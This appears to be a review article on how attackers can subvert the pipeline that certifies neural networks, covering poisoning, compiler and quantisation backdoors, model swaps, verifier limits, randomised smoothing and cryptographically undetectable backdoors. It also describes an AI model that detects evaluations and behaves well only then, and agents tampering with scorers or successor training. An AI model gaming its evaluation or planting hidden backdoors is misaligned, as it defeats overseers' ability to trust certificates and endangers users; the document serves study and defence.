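# How attackers can subvert the development and testing process that certifies an AI system

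## What an AI certificate claims and where an attacker can break it

In certification, an engineer, an auditor or a public authority establishes that a system meets a stated requirement before people rely on it. Aircraft and medical devices go through this process, and regulators are working out how AI systems could. Here, a certificate means any formal statement that an AI system meets a requirement, such as a mathematical proof, a test result, an audit report or a regulatory approval. The evidence for it comes from the development pipeline, which runs from data collection through training, testing and conversion to deployment. An attacker who tampers with the pipeline can therefore change the system while leaving the evidence looking the same.

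Conventional engineered systems are easier to certify than learned ones. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes the traditional procedure as a mix of mathematical principles and empirical evidence. Engineers trace the possible execution paths, try a large but finite number of inputs and events, and prove parts of the design correct. Much of this fails for a neural network. The network computes its answer through intermediate numbers, often millions of them, that have no names an engineer could check against known facts. Training is also partly random, so proofs about its outcome rarely apply. Aviation regulators have still begun work on certifying neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a roadmap in 2020 that foresaw fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035, and in 2022 the US Federal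 Aviation Administration reported on a network that guides small aircraft to a runway.

A certificate contains a claim about one particular model, meaning a network with a fixed set of weights (the numbers that training produces), and evidence for that claim. It also depends on the assumption, seldom written down, that the system in use is that same model. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) opens with this assumption. It argues that developers can't be sure the deployed model is the one they designed if a compiler has translated it into code for a particular chip.

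Certificates differ in how much they cover. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, such as all images within a small distance of one photograph. A statistical test covers a sample and supports an estimate for other inputs of the same sort. In a third-party audit, an outsider examines the model, the records or the developer's procedures, usually with whatever access the developer grants. A regulatory approval is an authority's decision, normally based on proofs, tests and audits that other people supplied, so flaws in that evidence carry over to the approval. In an early case in 2018, regulators approved a medical device that uses machine learning to make screening decisions by itself.

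### A road-sign classifier from data to deployment

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe three small road-sign classifiers that researchers at the West University of Timisoara built for this annual contest of verification programs. The networks sort photographs of German signs into 43 classes, and the best one labels 96.45% of the German test images correctly. Suppose a carmaker wants to certify such a network, and an attacker wants it to read a stop sign with a small white square on it as a speed limit.

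Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input feature or circumstance the attacker chose. Here the trigger is the white square. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

The attacker can start with the training data. The carmaker needs many thousands of labelled photographs and probably buys or scrapes some of them, so the attacker slips in photographs of stop signs that have the white square on them and are labelled "speed limit". *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how well training pipelines resist such attacks, reports that practitioners consider it a credible threat that an attacker could control part of the training data, because many datasets come from crowdsourcing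 or social media. Moderation and limits on how much data each source can contribute make it hard to control a large part. The carmaker then trains the system with clean code and keeps an accurate training log. The system scores well on the test because ordinary test images have no white square. In a comparison by Clifford and colleagues, the original attack of this type, from 2017, had an average success rate of 92.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 2.4%. They warn that these figures are rough because the attacks they compare used different models and datasets.

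An attacker can compromise training without altering the dataset, so an inspector who checks every stored image will find nothing wrong. Most image classifiers train on randomly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of each picture, a practice called augmentation. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) presents three attacks that work through the random settings of common augmentation routines and leave the stored images unchanged. Other researchers have planted backdoors by reordering the data before training, or by altering the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors as it learns. The carmaker may not control the training itself. For example, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) includes the case in which a customer supplies the data and network design to a commercial service that has full control over the training.

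During model selection, developers train several candidates and keep one. Some use a search program to design the arrangement of layers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists such programs as one of four broad ways to hide a backdoor in a network's structure. This type of backdoor can survive complete retraining, though the earliest version only let an attacker cause errors, not choose which ones. More simply, whoever selects the model can pick a compromised candidate from several with similar scores. In that case, the dataset still passes inspection and the reported scores are accurate.

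An attacker who targets testing does not need to touch the model. They can tamper with the test images, their labels or the scorer (the program that decides whether a model has passed). Leaking the test images into the training set also raises the score. The records of data collection and training stay correct, as does any proof about the weights, and the test report has its usual form and signature.

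The next step is to convert the network, because the car's chip cannot run it as trained. A compiler turns it into machine code, and engineers often quantise the weights, which means storing them with less precision. Researchers have built backdoors that lie dormant at full precision and become active only after quantisation. Clifford and colleagues altered a widely used compiler so that it adds the backdoor itself. Their attack had a 100% success rate and no effect on clean inputs. After such an attack, the evidence from the earlier steps is still true of the network before conversion, but the car runs the converted version.

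Finally, at deployment, an attacker can replace the legitimate weights with those of a separately trained, poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a model swap and single it out as a concern, whereas they think crude damage to the weights is easy to spot. Small changes may be enough for an attack. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes one on deployed models that overwrites only a few of a network's filters. An attacker might also change the deployment environment, meaning the hardware, software, number format and order of operations used to run the model. Such a change would not contradict even the results of tests on the compiled file.

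So the later an attacker tampers with the system, the more of the evidence stays literally true. Defenders can't just move their checks to the end of the pipeline, because Clifford and colleagues found that some backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. They conclude that security needs provenance for the whole pipeline, meaning a record of where data, code and weights came from and what was done to them.

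### The attackers

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on machine learning by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a certificate, the most important factor is which steps an attacker can reach. Five types of attacker cover most cases.

A data supplier can reach only the data, and only part of it. This attacker cannot be sure that the poisoned examples will survive filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne compare poisoning public web data to spraying and praying. An outside intruder who steals credentials or compromises a tool that the developer installs may reach any step. Such an intruder could carry out the compiler attack by supplying a ready-compiled model, an unaudited compiler, or new code for a public compiler project.

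Insiders already have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. They can read the data filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and states as the most likely, but note that the two overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. They leave ordinary criminals off their main list because stealing a model or extorting a ransom pays better.

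Unlike all of these, the dishonest developer controls the evidence as well as the model. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can override security controls and influence internal reviews, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud among the precedents. That case is a close precedent. Software in the cars detected the official test and cut emissions while it ran, like a backdoor in reverse, where the trigger produces good behaviour.

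Finally, the AI system under test could subvert its own certification. If a model can distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, it can behave well during the evaluation and differently in ordinary use, without any outside attacker. A model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer may also have access to the scorer or to the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as attackers because of this access.

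Defenders vary in access too. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect its weights.

### Why ten thousand clean tests do not exclude a trigger

Suppose the road-sign network passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. This bound is good enough for many purposes, but it holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

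Now suppose the network contains a trigger that occurs by chance once in 10^12 inputs. The probability of finding it in 10,000 tests is about 10^-8, and a tester would need about three trillion tests for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that attackers break the usual statistical assumption in two ways: they can send inputs unlike those in the test set, and they can find a single input that fails and send it every time. An attacker who knows the trigger can therefore make the network fail at will, however rarely the trigger occurs by chance.

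In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot describe the same difficulty in terms of bounds. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but a security guarantee needs grounds for confidence that at most n exist.

Whether a tester can find a backdoor by searching for its trigger depends on the trigger. The image trigger of Clifford and colleagues is a faint pattern over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colours, which gives 300 yes-or-no choices and about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns, too many to search. Their text trigger, which depends on the spacing of the word "and", is much weaker. It has roughly 4.8 million possibilities, and they claim only that this would stop a casual defender. A determined defender who knew the scheme could probably try them all. However, the pattern does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so no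 ordinary test set would have contained it. White-box access helps in some cases, but cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can find.

### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a property for every input in a stated set. A typical property is that the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than a small amount. A common method starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes, layer by layer, a range wide enough to contain every value that could occur. If the score of the correct class stays above all the others even in the worst case, the property holds. If not, the verifier can split the set of inputs into smaller pieces and try again. Most of the strongest current tools use a refined version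 of this method.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if it can also settle every case, finding either a proof or a counterexample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the tradeoff between the two. Complete methods give an exact answer but scale badly. Sound but incomplete methods handle larger networks, but they sometimes decline to certify a true property. Certification can tolerate the effort an incomplete verifier wastes, but it cannot give up soundness, because an unsound verifier issues false certificates.

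The 2026 contest posed 45 questions about the road-sign networks, using three images for each of the three networks and five limits on how much any pixel could change. The best tool found counterexamples to 36 and left nine open, and no tool proved any. Nobody had attacked these networks, so evidently a network can be highly accurate on a test set without being provably stable around a photograph. On soundness, Ladner and colleagues record at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for the winner, which settled 3,164 questions correctly.

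Those counts may be too low. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so a tool loses points for a false "proved" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One set had 200 questions about image transformers, and its designers had removed cases with easily found counterexamples. The tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. The tenth-placed tool may have the better method for such networks, but the scoring could not distinguish that from false proofs.

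Even a sound proof covers only some inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that verifiers check small, somewhat arbitrary neighbourhoods around particular inputs, and that nobody can list in advance every natural input that will matter. An image of a stop sign with a white square on it can lie outside all of these neighbourhoods.

### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of scale by changing the classifier. It turns any network f, which Cohen and colleagues call the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Small changes to x have little effect on this vote because the copies are already very noisy.

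The certified radius is the distance around an input within which the model's answer is guaranteed not to change. Let pA be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class, and pB an upper bound on the share for any other class. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of g stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

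The proof finds the worst case for two classes when an attacker shifts the image by a distance d. Among all base classifiers that give the winning class a share pA before the shift, the one that loses the most votes divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After the shift, the winning class's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), the radius the general formula gives when pB is 1 − pA. Because this classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

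With σ at 0.5, pA at 0.99 and pB at 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. In a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1, which the certificate covers. Turning two pixels white moves it about 1.41, which is outside the radius. Turning a 3-by-3 black patch white changes nine pixels by 1 each, a distance of √9 = 3, so the certificate gives no information about the resulting image. The carmaker can therefore obtain a correct certificate while an attacker's white-square trigger still works. Taking more votes would not extend the radius enough to cover the patch. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 noisy copies even if f gives the same answer everywhere, and at σ = 0.5 that radius is only 2.

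A larger σ can extend the radius, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper's best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified on 49% of images. The best classifier for a radius of 3 was correct and certified on only 12%, and its ordinary accuracy was 44%. The guarantees also have a small chance of error because the vote shares come from sampling. With 100,000 copies per image, the chance that a stated radius was wrong was at most 0.1%.

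The theorem holds for any base classifier whatever, which is its great practical merit. It follows that the theorem holds for a backdoored one.

A trigger can also work inside the certified radius if the backdoor is added after certification. The compiler built by Clifford and colleagues does this, so the model in the car is no longer the one in the proof. Their trigger is a faint pattern that changes 300 values. If each moved by as much as 10 steps out of 255, the image would move about 0.68, well inside a radius of 1.16. Adding noise before the image reaches the compiled network would probably spoil this trigger. But if the same compiler also handles the noise and the voting, it can check for the trigger before the noise is added.

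### Whether the adversary is there

Some question whether certification should include guarantees against hostile inputs. Valentin argues that these guarantees matter only where one assumes an adversary. Adversarial inputs, which somebody designs to cause a mistake, take careful construction and hardly ever arise in nature, so a system that nobody attacks doesn't need a defence against them. Goodfellow makes a related point about one hardened ImageNet model, which gave up some accuracy on ordinary images and was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1% of the inputs.

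Valentin would leave formal guarantees out of certification requirements even where an adversary exists, for two reasons. The first is the amount of computation they require, though this objection is now somewhat weaker. The thesis relied on the 2021 contest, where the image networks were far smaller than those in practical use, but in 2026 the winning verifier settled all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters. The second is that a proof covers very few of the possible images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a proof allows each to change by up to 0.1 in either direction, it covers at most 0.2^d of the space of possible images, where d is the number of pixel values, and this fraction is practically zero for any real photograph. Valentin concedes that natural images may also fill only a tiny part of that space, which would weaken the objection, but knew of no study that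 had measured it.

The condition about an adversary seems right, and an attacked pipeline meets it. The attacker chose a trigger that is rare in nature and intends to use it, so its rarity is not reassuring. Goodfellow's trade-off also changes, because Goodfellow treats the share of hostile inputs as independent of the model, but someone who has installed a backdoor has a strong reason to send inputs that activate it.

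Valentin's preferred protections, mainly hiding the weights and training data from the attacker and keeping strangers away from the sensor, fit this situation poorly. An insider already has the weights, a data supplier provided part of the data, and the same secrecy would hinder an outside auditor. Valentin accepts that certification of any kind becomes nearly impossible if the attacker has access to the hardware, since they can alter the code or swap parts of the computer. Someone who controls the compiler can also alter the code, without physical access to the car.

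## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, no feasible amount of computation can distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even if the auditor reads every weight. A better search would therefore not find the backdoor. Each proof covers only a particular type of network, and most assume that some mathematical problem is as hard as it appears.

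*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first of these proofs. In its example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the classifier on applications it had held back and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Snoogle can then sell these changes to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

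In the paper's definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to slightly alter any input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The trigger can therefore differ from one input to the next, unlike the white square on the stop sign.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the models this procedure produces from those the honest training algorithm produces. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. It fails if the rates at which it labels the two kinds of model "backdoored" differ by a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient test fails with black-box access, and white-box undetectable if every efficient test fails even with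 white-box access. Either kind implies that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data, because otherwise a test could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy.

### A backdoor that opens with a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple, detectable backdoor. The attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits, one per group. An extra part of the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all n groups match, the network returns the answer encoded in one chosen input number. Otherwise it returns the original model's answer. An arbitrary input matches with probability 2^-n, but someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. Because the string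 is stored in the network, anyone who reads the network can find it and use the backdoor.

A digital signature removes part of this weakness. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The attacker stores only the public key in the network. The network reads one part of the input as a message w, one bit as a requested answer y, and another part as a signature σ. If σ is a valid signature of w and y together, the network returns y. Otherwise, it returns the original model's answer.

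The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so anyone who finds an input on which they differ has forged a signature, even if they hold both models and can read all the weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and almost all cryptography already depends on that assumption. Seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help, because old signatures are no use for forging new ones. If the bank caught some of Snoogle's customers, it could block their applications but could not work out what the next triggered application would look like.

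The construction works for any classifier, and the attacker does not need the training data. It also tends to survive further training, because the signature check returns "invalid" on every input that the bank can produce, so training produces no signal to change the weights that perform the check. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the design to image classifiers.

However, an auditor with white-box access can see that the network contains a signature check, which no honest loan classifier needs. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider this check easy to discover by inspection. The proof shows that an audit that relies on queries alone cannot rule out a backdoor of this type, no matter how many queries the auditor makes.

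### Honest data, honest training and dishonest random numbers

The white-box construction uses an older type of model called random Fourier features. It is a network with one hidden layer whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the input and takes its cosine. Training only sets how much each unit counts in a final vote:

answer(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

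Here gᵢ is the random list of weights for unit i, gᵢ·x is the weighted sum, bᵢ is a random shift, and wᵢ is the trained weight on the unit's output.

Snoogle first picks a secret key k, a list of numbers that are mostly zero. It then draws each gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that gᵢ·k falls very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, −1.5 or 2.5. Snoogle follows the agreed algorithm for everything else, using the bank's own data. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds k to the input. This shifts the sum inside each cosine by nearly a half-integer, which shifts the angle by nearly an odd multiple of π and changes the cosine's sign. Because this happens in every hidden unit, the vote reverses and so does the answer. The network has no separate part for detecting a trigger that an auditor could find.

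The tampering leaves a pattern in the weights. They gather in thin parallel layers along the direction of k and follow the usual bell curve in all other directions, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Someone who knows k can see the layers immediately, but anyone else must find one direction in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions. This is a form of a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers assumes that no such algorithm exists. Any efficient test for the backdoor would also solve the problem, because one could take weights of unknown origin, run the rest of the training honestly, and apply the test to the finished model.

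This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get k, which activates the backdoor on every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not implement the construction. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using only two standard Python libraries for numerical work. They ran statistical tests on the weights and on the models' behaviour, and detected no difference between clean and backdoored models. These few tests add little to a proof that covers all efficient tests. The implementation is more useful for showing that an attacker needs no special cryptographic software, although some steps required derivations that the original paper does not spell out.

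### What this means for certificates of robustness

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors "a significant roadblock" to certifying robustness. Suppose a training algorithm always produces perfectly robust classifiers, with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, the result is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell it from the robust one.

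A sound verifier never issues false certificates, so it must decline to certify any input of the backdoored classifier, as long as the radius is large enough to include the trigger. If it regularly certified inputs of the robust classifier, it could be used to distinguish the two classifiers, and the proof rules that out for any efficient verifier. An efficient sound verifier must therefore decline to certify the robust classifier as well. The argument does not apply to a complete verifier, because it may take exponential time. Less demanding evidence, such as an accuracy score or a failed search for adversarial examples, will look equally good for both classifiers.

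Whether the 2022 constructions produce such a pair depends on the auditor's access. The signature construction does so against an auditor who can only query the model. The white-box case is weaker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that, in the random-features construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage.

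The outsider's method must also work about as well on honest networks of the same type, since otherwise it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. Those honest networks were therefore not robust either. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the construction does not provide a robust model and a vulnerable one that cannot be told apart. That would require a training algorithm that produces robust models, together with a white-box backdoor for that algorithm.

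### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot detect

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor that gives its owner a provable advantage. They place three constraints on the network:

- The first layer is a table of m by n random bell-curve numbers that training leaves unchanged. It compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. They cannot turn a small difference into a very large one, or a large difference into a very small one.
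- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values 0 to 255.

The attacker tampers only with the first layer. They choose a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and draw each row of the layer's weight table so that its weighted sum with z is almost zero. The first layer then gives nearly the same result for x + z as for x, and the later layers cannot separate the two. Anyone who knows z can therefore add it to any input without noticeably changing the output.

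This backdoor is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. It suits a network with a compressing layer, because such a layer must nearly erase some directions, and the backdoor is knowledge of one of them. The constraint on the later layers also keeps them from adding vulnerabilities of their own, as the security proof requires. The backdoor could do harm in a system that compares inputs, for instance by making a heavily altered photograph match the original, but it would not make the road-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. The owner could also use z to prove who trained the model.

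Undetectability here is statistical, meaning that the honest and tampered distributions are nearly identical, so even unlimited computing power would not help an auditor tell them apart. Under computational undetectability, the distributions clearly differ, but finding the difference would take too long, and a faster algorithm could change that. An honest table of this shape very probably has lists like z as well, so finding one does not prove that anybody tampered with the table. Bogdanov and colleagues need a hardness assumption only to show that outsiders cannot find such a list. If the assumption failed, outsiders could use the backdoor too, but the auditor would be no better at detecting it.

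The distributions of tampered and honest tables do not match perfectly. Some tables have more lists like z than others, and the attacker's method draws those tables too often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the distributions is of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. This distance is the largest possible gap between how often a test flags tampered models and how often it flags honest ones. A simple test, which adds up the squares of all the entries in the table, nearly achieves this gap. In an honest table, the sum is mn on average, with a typical scatter of √(2mn). Tampering removes almost all of each row's length along z, which lowers the average by about m, or √(m/(2n)) times the scatter.

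They measure the owner's advantage as the backdoor's strength. This is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can produce with any pair of inputs, divided by the largest difference that the owner ever gets with z. It is at least of the order of

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. Suppose a network compresses a million pixel values into a thousand numbers. The gap is then about 0.03, leaving aside constants and the logarithmic factor, so an auditor who guesses whether a model is honest does barely better than a coin toss. The factor 2^(n/m) is 2^1000.

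A gap of this size is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor who received about a thousand such models, each with a freshly drawn first layer, could combine the weak evidence from each. Eggen and colleagues point out that the advantage in a second 2022 construction, for a different kind of random network, also vanishes as the network grows but is not negligible.

The guarantees are much weaker for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns small greyscale pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. The network placed a picture of an ankle boot altered with the backdoor closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot. But the theorem guarantees neither concealment nor an advantage at this size, because the first layer compressed n = 784 values into only m = 256. The estimate √(m/n) is then 0.57,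 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, which the formula divides by 448. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for future work.

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a much stronger backdoor in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. Someone with the secret list could keep the change in output to a few parts in ten billion, while the best of three methods available to an outsider reduced it only to between 0.03 and 0.13. The statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong. The researchers think efficient tests would still fail to detect them, but have not proved it.

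### Which networks and attackers the proofs cover

Apart from the signature version, the constructions so far depend on a layer of random weights that training never changes. In most networks in use, training changes every layer, so nobody can write down the distribution that weights without a backdoor should follow. A proof that the backdoor is undetectable needs that distribution as a baseline for the backdoored weights.

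Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by building their own comparison model. They take a trained image classifier and alter only its last, fully connected layers. In each of these layers, they choose a secret direction with few non-zero entries, add small random multiples of it to some of the weights, and cover the change with random noise. The trigger sends a signal along these directions to the class the attacker wants. The comparison model is the original classifier with only the noise added. They prove that, under a condition on how confident the original classifier is, the noise alone changes none of its answers. Telling the two models apart is then at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. The second 2022 construction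 also relies on the presumed difficulty of sparse PCA, which follows from another conjecture, that it is hard to find a hidden, fully connected group of points in a random graph.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time for three architectures. Three well-known detectors did little better than chance on CIFAR-10 and on image sets of house numbers and German road signs. The attack lowered ordinary accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice if the original score were on record.

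Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce a classifier with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a sound detector must return the same result for any two models whose outputs match on every input, so it does not matter how the comparison model was produced. That is correct if the question is whether a model has a backdoor. But a certifier can ask the easier question of whether the recorded training run produced these weights. The noise would then be evidence of tampering, and comparing the weights with a stored copy would answer the question.

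Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. The backdoor works on a convolutional network and on a vision transformer, two common designs for image classification. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can detect it in practice.

The broadest results use program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that reading its code reveals no more than running it. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues used it in 2024 to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. Known methods of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, and the backdoored models are compared with honest models that must also contain obfuscated circuits. An auditor who found such a circuit in an ordinary commercial model would have good reason to reject it. Eggen and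 colleagues also describe a design by Draguns and colleagues for transformer language models, in which no efficient search can trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights. The design hides the trigger but does not fully hide that the model has a backdoor.

Later work on the lattice assumption favours the attacker. The 2022 proof needed lattice problems to be hard for quantum computers, but Collins and colleagues cite a later proof by Vafa and colleagues that derives the hardness of continuous learning with errors from an assumption about ordinary computers.

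All these attackers control the random numbers, the weights or the architecture. A data supplier controls none of them, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limits the backdoors a supplier can hide. The theorem concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those labels amounts to learning the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, so a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, training cannot install it in the model either.

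Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack success rate and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The result gives an auditor only limited reassurance, because the defender must already have examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem, which is usually the harder one when nobody knows whether a backdoor exists.

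### Defences that do not rely on detection

If inspecting the finished model cannot show whether it has a backdoor, the client can try to control how the provider trains it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to secure the random numbers used in training. The client can supply them, the provider can prove that it sampled them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

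This only helps if the provider uses those numbers. With a cryptographic proof of computation, a provider can show that it ran a stated algorithm on stated data. Such a proof is not enough by itself, since Snoogle did run the agreed algorithm. Combined with random numbers that the client trusts, it would rule out every construction described above, including those that add a signature check or edit the weights after training.

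Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, although practical versions exist for some cases. The client must also be able to specify the whole procedure in advance. A client who only rents the provider's computers can do this, but a bank that pays for expertise leaves the choice of architecture and algorithm to the provider, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder. The proof also doesn't protect against a supplier who poisons the data, because it only shows that the provider trained the model correctly on the data it was given.

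A client can instead use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if the model's numerical output is bounded, two inputs much closer together than the scale of the noise will get nearly equal averages. This holds whoever built the model, but to choose the noise level the client needs to know how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and can use error-correcting codes so that a signature survives the noise. Enough noise to defeat such a trigger may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

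Adding noise to an input and averaging the model's answers has a second limit. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) observe that a malicious trainer can make the model wrong on a chosen input and on everything near it, so the average is also wrong. For example, a trainer could make a tax authority's fraud detector clear a favoured person's tax return, and the detector would still clear it after any small change.

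Their own method removes a backdoor without first detecting it. It builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong results for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The random shift makes it unlikely that any of the three steps involves a faulty input. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

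When the correct answers lie close to a linear function, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues estimate the answer for an input by querying the model at two random points on a straight line through it. They extrapolate from the two answers to the input, repeat this and take the median of the estimates. Each point on its own is a typical input, and the model has to be accurate on typical inputs to pass the client's tests, so the attacker cannot control the answers by corrupting the area around one target. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model would need at least about one example per variable. However, the basic method magnifies small errors roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

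The guarantee depends on the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the attacker cannot change. The method works when that relationship is close to linear, to a polynomial, or to a class of simple yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The client must also know how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that road signs or loan applications meet these conditions.

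*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) also gives reason to doubt that one method could work for all networks. It studies a game in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. In this game, efficient defence is possible for some classes of functions that cannot be learned efficiently, but impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation. Neural networks with unrestricted structure form such a class because they can compute whatever a digital circuit can.

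## Experiments on programs that formally verify neural networks

A verifier that is sound for the network as it actually runs will not certify a backdoored classifier. But since 2020, researchers have repeatedly obtained false certificates from well-known verifiers. Most verifiers analyze networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, while the computers that run them round after almost every step. Attacks can exploit this difference without cryptography.

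### How a verifier bounds an output

A neuron might compute 2a − b from two inputs, a and b, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes this range to the next layer.

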